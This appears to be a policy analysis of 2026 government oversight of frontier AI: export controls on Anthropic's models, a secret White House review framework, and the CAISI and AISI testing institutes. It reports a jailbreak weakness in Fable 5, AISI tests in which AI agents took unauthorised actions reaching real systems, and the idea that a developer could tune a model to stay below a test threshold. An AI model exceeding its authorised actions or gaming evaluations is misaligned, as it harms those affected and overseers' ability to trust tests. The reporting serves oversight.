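Four members of the House of Representatives from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter of 18 June, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether officials had first requested a voluntary pause, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and whether unrestricted models could do the same things. They also asked whether the department had skipped a consultation process that the statute requires. The answers would help show whether the order was an emergency measure or a punishment.

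### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on an approved list, and to let its foreign employees use the model again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

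Lutnick set out three undertakings by Anthropic in his letter of 30 June, which Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes from a Reuters report:

- to look for security risks in the models and deal with them without waiting to be asked;
- to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to tell the government about any malicious activity.

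The second undertaking expanded during the talks. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick described it as applying only to the two models under control, but by 30 June it also covered models that Anthropic had not yet built.

A promise to work with officials on releases does not commit a developer to wait for their approval. The government can veto a release because Lutnick can send another letter. On 26 June he reserved the right to tighten the licence requirement again and to change the approved list "at any time". After lifting the controls, he wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Licensing systems work by granting approval, and President Trump had said in his executive order of 2 June that the government was not creating one.

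So the government gained a veto over releases in practice, although a court might not uphold it. It is harder to show that Anthropic gained influence over release decisions. The company wanted its models back, and got them after making concessions. It also wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. Congress has not passed such a law, and the government blocked Anthropic's models without such a process.

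Anthropic's best opportunity for influence is in the technical standards. It proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. Anthropic is drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. There is no sign yet that officials have adopted it, but if they do, the next dispute over a model may be decided by a test that Anthropic helped write. The June weakness would probably have scored low on that test.

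Anthropic also offered the government early access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this extended almost two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the June order.

The government's influence on the company is easier to see. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. It also blocks harmless programming work more often, which makes the product somewhat worse for ordinary users. Anthropic considered the original behaviour routine defensive work and did not think the problem was serious, so it probably would not have made this change that month without the order.

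Anthropic had another reason to settle, because it was preparing to list its shares. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) notes that the risk of the government switching off the company's models at will could have hurt the listing.

### OpenAI's delayed launch

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

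Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. OpenAI used softer language in public, saying that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback. The limited release began on 26 June.

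OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable, but wrote on X that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a different power from choosing its customers. Someone has to make the safety decision, and the government has a decent claim to take part in it. Choosing customers lets officials decide which bank or software company gets a better tool than its rivals. Unless they publish their criteria, a company they leave out cannot tell whether the reason was security, politics or slow correspondence.

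It is not clear how voluntary OpenAI's decision was. OpenAI might have chosen a gradual release anyway. It had been discussing the launch with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline, it planned two more weeks of safety testing before the full launch, and Anthropic had limited an earlier version of Mythos to selected partners in April. But it is hard to believe OpenAI would have let officials clear its customers one by one if it had been free to refuse, and the previous two weeks had shown what could happen to a company the government considered uncooperative.

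OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about when Altman had hoped. The company's cooperation may have secured that date, or officials may simply have finished their checks.

### The White House evaluation framework

In an order of 2 June, Trump told agencies to write a voluntary framework by 1 August for reviewing models before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Semafor reported that the three companies apparently had not seen the details of the final version when the White House invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended.

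The White House has kept the framework private, though not all of it is secret in the same way.

| Part of the review | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Taking part is voluntary, and a release needs no licence | Public, in the June order |
| The government may have a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it | Public, in the June order |
| The director of the NSA decides which models count | Public, in the June order |
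| The tests of hacking ability, and the threshold for review | Classified; officials share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| The text of the framework | The order does not classify it, but the White House will not publish it |
| Which models fall under it, and how the review works | Known only from unnamed sources |
| Who the trusted partners are | Unknown |

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's text comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models (those the public cannot download) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and several officials share the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that limits employees' access and logs everyone who uses the model.

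In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes the last point to mean that a developer's own staff might lose some use of the model. That would hurt developers, because they use unreleased models for their own work.

The framework excludes open models. That could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. But according to Nolan, smaller and open-source developers worried that the framework would entrench closed models with apparent government approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington.

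Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed in the framework, or what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google changed with their comments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Huang, who advocates open models, met Trump and Lutnick in the week before the deadline. The outcome may favor Nvidia, but the draft that officials had already shown to three developers may have excluded open models before Huang arrived.

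Secrecy was one of the main complaints in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give a civilian agency that role. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that other lawmakers attacked an "ad-hoc" strategy. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy research group, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

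Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train a model to stay just below the threshold. But publishing the list of trusted partners, or the procedure for a company to dispute a finding, seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### Voluntary talks with a threat behind them

On 19 October, The Information published an interview with Michael, by then a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force responsible for relations with developers. According to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), he agreed when asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He cited the action against Anthropic as proof that the government would use them, and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool.

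The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called this a possible case of jawboning, in which officials use threats rather than law to get what they want from private companies. It argued that companies negotiate "voluntary" commitments knowing that the government may punish those that refuse, but without knowing what counts as a breach, who decides, or what the punishment will be. Cato also feared that a president could use the same vagueness against a company whose model he considered "too woke".

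The charge fits some of the evidence well. Industry representatives told Politico in June that companies were afraid to press the White House for clear rules because aggressive lobbying might bring export controls or other retaliation (The Next Web, 2026). If that is right, the threat affected not only the release of models but also companies' willingness to argue about policy, which they have every right to do. It also makes their influence harder to measure, because a company that stays quiet may be either content or afraid.

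Cato overstates its case in two places. It claims that a company cannot turn to the courts. Lawsuits are slow and risky, but a customer had already sued over the June order, and Anthropic had won in court against most of the government's measures in the Pentagon dispute. Cato also treats a failure to "cooperate" as the trigger for new controls, but Michael promised to act with urgency "should there ever be a real issue", which ties the threat to danger rather than disobedience.

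How the halt should be judged therefore depends largely on how dangerous Fable 5 was. If the weakness Amazon found gave the public powerful hacking tools, the government had good reason to stop the model whatever Anthropic said, and asked first only as a courtesy. If the weakness was trivial, the government stopped the model mainly because Anthropic refused its request. The available evidence suggests the weakness was trivial, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

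The argument for speed is that waiting risked more harm than acting, even if officials turned out to be wrong. On the Friday, they had a report from a large technology company that users could get round the safeguards on one of the most capable hacking models in the world. If they waited and the report was correct, attackers could break into systems in the meantime, and withdrawing the model later would not undo the damage. If they acted and the report was wrong, customers would lose a product for a few weeks. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which sells Anthropic's models, thought the government was "right to act" on such information but had found that its only regulatory tool was an export control (The Next Web, 2026).

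That reasoning supports the first few days of the halt better than the rest. The halt itself harmed security, because network defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, and each further day gave officials more time to test Amazon's claim. Earlier testing might not have avoided the problem, since the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and changed its mind about the model three days after release.

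Export controls are also a poor fit for the danger of misuse, since an American criminal could have misused Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that such controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home. A domestic law could let officials halt a model immediately for a fixed number of days, but require them to give the developer their evidence and persuade a judge before extending the halt. Anthropic and Microsoft have both asked for clearer government powers, although neither has proposed these exact terms.

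Michael, however, spoke against new regulation in September. He preferred to let companies develop products and to enforce existing laws when problems occur, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. The halt to Fable 5 roughly fits that approach because the model was already on sale, but the restrictions on GPT-5.6 do not, because officials imposed them before the public could use the model.

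## Government testing institutes that need the companies' permission

The American government can force a model off the market, as it did with Fable 5, but officials first need to find out whether the model is dangerous. This is largely CAISI's job in the United States and AISI's in Britain. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model before release, so both test what developers agree to show them.

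### What the developers agree to

CAISI signed its first agreements in August 2024, when it was the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the institute access to "major new models" before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements to the companies. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

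Outsiders know the terms of the American agreements only from summaries. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, withheld the 2024 memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities", according to a spokesperson quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

The UK government has published its memoranda with three developers, but they contain little about testing. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one sentence on the company's research with AISI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists things the two sides "may" do, such as set up a programme for sharing technical information. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific,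 and gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. None of the companies promises in its memorandum to give AISI a model before launch. AISI often gets one anyway, so the working terms are either unpublished or unwritten.

It is still possible to piece together how a test goes.

The developer decides which model to offer and when. NIST's summary does not define a "major" model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute can test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", but not every model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. No published term requires developers to provide a model a minimum number of days before launch. Good tests are slow to build (the Zero Energy network took AISI five months), so a tester who gets a model a week before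 launch can do little more than run existing tests.

The developer then often removes some or all of the safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers want this because safeguards hide what a model can do, and an attacker may find a way round them. At other times, testers test the safeguards themselves. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes deep access to their systems in 2025 so that testers could attack the safeguards.

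Little is public about whose computers run the model during a test. The American agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can ask the model questions they would not want a company to see. AISI builds its own simulated networks, but the memoranda do not specify whether it holds a copy of a model or only connects to one on the developer's machines. If it only connects, the developer can end a test by closing the connection and may be able to watch the test.

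The developer is also among the first to see the results. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI had found many weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the United States, evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024 and shared its findings with the American institute, MeriTalk reported.

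The biggest gap in the public record is that neither the British memoranda nor the American summaries show whether a developer can delay a report, ask for cuts or refuse permission to publish.

Either the company or the government can probably end a testing agreement. The British memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and only Google DeepMind's has a fixed term, of 36 months. The exit terms of the American agreements are undisclosed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. It is therefore hard to see what law a company would break by leaving.

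### A poor institute and a richer one

| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About £66 million, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | A directorate of a ministry |
| Leadership | Acting director | Permanent director |
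| Staff | Small, with recent departures | Specialists who accept less than private-sector pay |
| Work done | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by October 2025 |
| Publication | Halted during 2026 | Continuing |

The Associated Press estimates that CAISSI's budget is about one-eighth of AISI's. The extra £120 million for AISI equals roughly 16 years of CAISSI's current funding. Their output is harder to compare because one institute counts evaluations and the other counts models.

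CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the administration pushed him out after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. Testing institutes have good reason to watch for conflicts of interest, since most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. But Burns had dealt with the obvious conflict by giving up his shares, so the administration's dispute with Anthropic seems the likelier reason for his removal. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been standing in since.

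By the summer CAISSI had also stopped publishing its evaluations. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the head of the White House science office to ask for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick, whose department includes CAISSI, only received a copy, so Budd evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

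Six weeks later Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained to Lutnick about the missing leadership. Khanna (2026) also wrote that the institute had stopped releasing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

That detail makes it harder to blame the developers for the silence. American companies compete with the Chinese models and would gain from an official report that criticised them. CAISI also does not need permission to test a Chinese model it can download. A company whose own model had done badly might have welcomed the halt, but there is no public evidence that any company asked for it.

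In November the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI's managers had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but even with the president's attention, the institute would be of little use to anyone outside government if it still published nothing.

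### Seventeen days without new models

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without letting AISI test it first. American organisations did get access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had released a model without AISI's pre-release testing. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister had boasted in the House of Lords in June that AISI was among a handful of organisations to see both Mythos and Fable before release.

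People in Whitehall and at AISI were concerned, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The British government did not publicly criticise Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

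Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official defended the request, saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

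If so, the policy had not previously stopped AISI from testing models before release, since the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. American officials may always have tested first and usually finished in time for AISI to test too. Or they may have started to enforce a rule they had applied loosely.

Anthropic seems to have complied. It described Mythos 5.1 as available only to a set of American organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story. According to the same account, the companies had to choose between shutting out one of the world's best-resourced government testers and risking annoying the White House. The export controls in June had already given Anthropic some idea of what might happen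 if it annoyed the White House. It is less clear whether OpenAI complied. It declined to comment when a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The administration dropped the request in October. The Telegraph revealed the change on 11 October, according to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it was 40 days. Nobody has publicly explained the reversal, so it is impossible to tell whether British diplomacy, the companies or a change of mind in Washington caused it.

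In this case, the White House influenced the companies and, through them, another government. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have wanted the restriction. AISI had spent three years building trust with the developers, but that trust was not enough in September because the developers needed to keep the White House happy.

In 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI, too, had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although the companies had agreed to such testing at a summit in November 2023. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the government to name the companies that had refused. The government does not name them. When an MP asked in early 2026 about AISI's assessment of xAI's model Grok, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can test, because of "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel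 Parliament, 2026).

Ministers have not applied that rule evenly. They named Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra after AISI tested them. The policy therefore mainly hides refusals, and embarrassment is one of the few consequences a company faces for refusing in a voluntary system. Publishing a list of which companies gave access to which models, and when, would put some pressure on developers without a new law. It would reveal very little about how the tests work.

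A testing institute that loses access to closed models can still download and study open ones. The AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute that could only test open models would therefore be about half a year behind the best closed ones, and could not get a weakness fixed before launch.

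### Do testers go easy on companies they depend on?

An institute that expects to lose access if it embarrasses a company has a motive to treat that company gently. A set of results from summer 2026 is the best evidence that AISI does not do this.

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 cyber tests with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some of the agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and others used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of the tests, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, and some reached real systems outside the test. AISI found no resulting harm. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* links the risk to internet access, tools, login credentials and reduced safeguards.

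This was awkward for both companies and for AISI, which had been running the tests. It is also a good example of careful measurement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, warns that testers who only check whether an agent finished its task can miss a serious mistake. An agent might win a hacking exercise by attacking a computer that was never part of it, and a score based only on completion would count that as a success.

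There is no sign that companies retaliated against AISI for publishing its August findings, though the evidence covers only two companies over a few weeks. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but the White House's request explains that better than retaliation does, and OpenAI had as much reason to be annoyed by the findings.

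The Zero Energy results of 1 December were more alarming but are weaker evidence of independence. AISI had expected to use that test for months, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it with only about $50 of computing, according to Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. GPT-6 Astra solved it too. Both models did original security research during the test, something AISI had not seen before, and the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

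OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-launch version and that the model on sale had stricter protections. A company that sells a model for difficult professional work loses little when a government calls the model extraordinarily capable. It would probably mind far more if a government reported that the model's safeguards had failed or that the model had disobeyed instructions. An institute worried about losing access could therefore publish many frightening capability results and still withhold the findings that companies would most dislike. The August findings are stronger evidence of independence because they concerned disobedience.

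AISI published its report two weeks after OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had seen the results by the day before publication, when he gave a speech on controlling AI, but people who defend company networks had to wait until the Tuesday. AISI may have needed the time to write up and check its work, and publishing details of an attack too early can help attackers. Whatever the reason, a report published after a launch cannot affect that launch. If an agreement lets a company influence the publication date, the company can get most of the benefit of a softer report by delaying it, without changing the text.

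Softening of this kind would be hard for an outsider to detect, because it would involve which models the institute chose to test, which results it published, and how long it waited to publish them. The institute is much less likely to publish a false number, which would be riskier for everyone.

Both institutes also have a second job, working with the companies they test, which is in tension with the first. In a passage quoted by Whittaker, AISI described its 2025 work on safeguards as a way to inform governments and also "to help leading developers strengthen the security of their systems". CAISI is officially the industry's main contact in the American government for testing. Helping a company fix a flaw quietly is often the best thing a tester can do for the public, but the public may then never learn how bad the flaw was or how often the same company makes the same mistake.

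Parliament could ask about this, but AISI can be hard to reach. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the committee had requested a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September, when AISI proposed a date on which MPs would be away. The committee's inquiry was about AI and the workforce, so the delay is hardly evidence of a cover-up. It suggests that AISI responds faster to the companies whose models it needs than to the MPs who are supposed to oversee it, though a busy institute might have kept anyone waiting.

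On this record, AISI's published findings do not look lenient toward developers. Outsiders cannot judge its unpublished findings, or CAISI's findings from much of 2026, when CAISI published none.

### Company money and public money

Developers can also affect research by paying for it. The largest contribution identified in Britain, an offer of up to £200 million in credits and access for the biosecurity initiative, is separate from the Treasury's funding of AISI. The distinction matters because a company can stop renewing credits or let them expire, and researchers who have built their methods around its model would find it expensive to switch. It would be useful to know whether the donors can choose the research topics or see results early, and whether researchers may use the credits to look for faults in the donors' models.

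AISI's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover both security research and commercial plans. Anthropic was to explore AI for public services. OpenAI discussed the use of its models across government and a role in AI Growth Zones, the government's sites for data centres. Google DeepMind was to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and seek to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's school curriculum. None of the memoranda is a funding agreement, and Google DeepMind's expressly creates no financial commitments and adds that taking part will neither help nor hurt the company when it bids for public contracts.

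The science ministry signed all three agreements, and AISI was one of its directorates. The ministry therefore wanted investment and good prices from the same companies its staff were testing. Nobody has produced evidence that a minister asked AISI to go easy on a partner, but a harsh report would have been awkward for the rest of the ministry. The procurement clause only addresses the opposite worry, that a company might win contracts by cooperating. An institute with its own statute and a guaranteed right to publish would be better protected from both risks.

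OpenAI has requested more public funding for CAISSI. This would serve the company's interests, because a better-funded institute could test models faster and a favourable result from it would carry more weight with customers. It would probably serve the public as well. Lobbying for public funding also gives a company less control than donating, since the company cannot take the money back if it dislikes a report.

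The request has not worked so far. A draft bill by the representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for the institute, ten times its present budget, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate vote. The draft stalled because most Democrats disliked another part of it, which would have overridden state laws. In June, a procedural rule stopped lawmakers from adding more money for CAISI to a different bill. By November the institute had received no extra money, although a rich company, a Republican senator and several Democrats all wanted it to be stronger.

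### Consent or a legal right of entry

The argument for voluntary testing is that it has given governments a lot of access to models quickly. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and did not have to wait for Parliament to define a frontier model or for a court to interpret the definition. The terms can also change as fast as the technology, and NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible for this reason.

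Trust may also give testers deeper access than a law could. A law can order a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to order engineers to explain which safeguards worry them or to suggest attacks the testers have not thought of. A company that sees the tester as an opponent will have its lawyers decide what the law requires and provide only that. The best evidence that cooperation works is the weaknesses that companies fixed before release, although no public figures show how serious these were or how many the companies would have found on their own.

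The argument for a legal right to test models is that voluntary access is least reliable when testing is most needed. A company with a safe model has little to lose from a test, but one that suspects its model is dangerous, or is racing a competitor to launch, has more reason to offer a late or limited test. At present it can also refuse altogether without the public knowing. Private evaluators have the same weakness, because a developer can restrict their access or stop using them.

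The American agreements may also not have been entirely voluntary. CAISI announced its 2026 agreements a day after reports that the White House was considering compulsory reviews. The companies must have begun negotiating before those reports, but they may already have known that an order was possible and wanted to show that it was unnecessary. The order that Trump signed in June kept testing voluntary. The agreements may have contributed to that decision, but his general dislike of regulation would explain it just as well.

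British ministers have wavered on whether to legislate. In July 2025, when an MP asked about compulsory testing before release, the government promised AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In August 2026 Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law. As of November AISI still had no power to demand a model. Developers may have lobbied against a law, or they may have had influence without lobbying because ministers feared a law would drive them away.

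A British law would have limits. The most natural version would make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the European Union attaches duties to models on its market. That would work on a company that wanted British customers but did not want to be tested. It would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. If the White House had told OpenAI to withhold a model that British law required it to share, the company could have obeyed both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain. British businesses would then have lost the product, and AISI still could not have tested it.

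Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw a different lesson from September, which is that AISI should rely less on seeing models early. They want it to help build a British industry of private testers and to develop ways of tracing what AI agents do. AISI already has a good base for this in Inspect, its free evaluation software, which several other national institutes use. These plans are sensible, and AISI could pursue them without any company's consent. But the government would still not know what an unreleased model can do, which is what ministers most need to know before a launch.

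A law could set minimum requirements, and companies could still voluntarily offer more. It could require developers to give the institute a fixed number of days before launch to test a version of each major model without safeguards. It could also let the institute publish what it found after giving the developer time to fix it. Most of the useful conversations between engineers would probably continue, because developers also want to know about their models' flaws.

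Such a law would be more powerful in the United States, where the largest developers are based and no foreign government could easily order them to disobey it. However, all the major American developers except Meta have already agreed to let CAISI test their models, and it still publishes nothing. A legal right to test models would not change that unless Congress also protected the institute's right to publish from White House interference.

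## Private discoveries that changed public cyber defence priorities

Officials sometimes first hear about a danger from the company that found it, as happened at least twice in 2026. In April, Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In December, the US government announced that several AI companies had told it about weaknesses in encryption.

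A company that discovers something first can choose whom to tell, when and in how much detail. It can change what officials worry about without asking for any particular policy.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but released it only to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted maintainers of important software to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

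Anthropic chose the partners. The first group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

The company also briefed US officials, reportedly including staff at CISA and CAISI. But CISA reportedly still could not use the model two weeks after the launch, although the NSA could.

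Within days of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, reportedly called the heads of large American banks to an urgent meeting about the risk. Regulators had already worried about attacks on banks for years, but Anthropic almost certainly influenced the timing of the meeting, because it is hard to think of another reason to hold it that week.

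There is no public evidence that Anthropic asked for the meeting. It wanted to give defenders a head start and to choose those defenders itself. At first it did both, but by late June the Commerce Department was approving the list of organisations that could use the next version, Mythos 5.

### Was the April warning sound?

Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview, which gave officials evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished that test. The network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected bank.

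Software maintainers provided a different kind of check. In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. This is good evidence because Mozilla's engineers could examine each flaw themselves. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's larger claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, because most were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers.

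Critics suspected that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview were marketing. The model that caused the alarm was also the tool Anthropic was selling to deal with it, and the free credits would eventually run out. Calling a product too dangerous to sell openly is also very good publicity. AISLE, a security company that sells a competing service, showed small open models some of the code in which Mythos Preview had found flaws, and they recognised several of the same problems. That test was much easier than searching a whole program, because AISLE had already picked out the relevant code.

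Anthropic's warning about the danger looks sound, since the website shutdowns over PHP in October were the kind of event it had predicted. The accusation of marketing is more convincing when applied to the idea that defenders needed this particular model. A bank that heard the warning could also have fixed its known flaws faster, replaced old software or bought a rival's tool.

### What post-quantum cryptography does

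The December warning was about the mathematics that protects data, which is harder to replace than a faulty program.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key even though someone may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, a common method, a computer quickly multiplies two huge prime numbers, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the result. Elliptic curve cryptography uses another calculation of this kind. Similar methods produce digital signatures, which show, for example, that a software update came from its maker.

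A large enough quantum computer could reverse both calculations. Publicly known quantum computers are too small and fragile to do so, according to *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and replaces these calculations with problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The two main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given position. A person can do this by eye in two dimensions, but it seems infeasible in the hundreds of dimensions these standards use.

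Nobody has proved that factoring or lattice problems are hard, so a mathematician or an AI model could find a shortcut for either. Moving to the new lattice-based standards would help if the shortcut worked against RSA, which relies on factoring, but the new standards would themselves be vulnerable if it worked against lattices.

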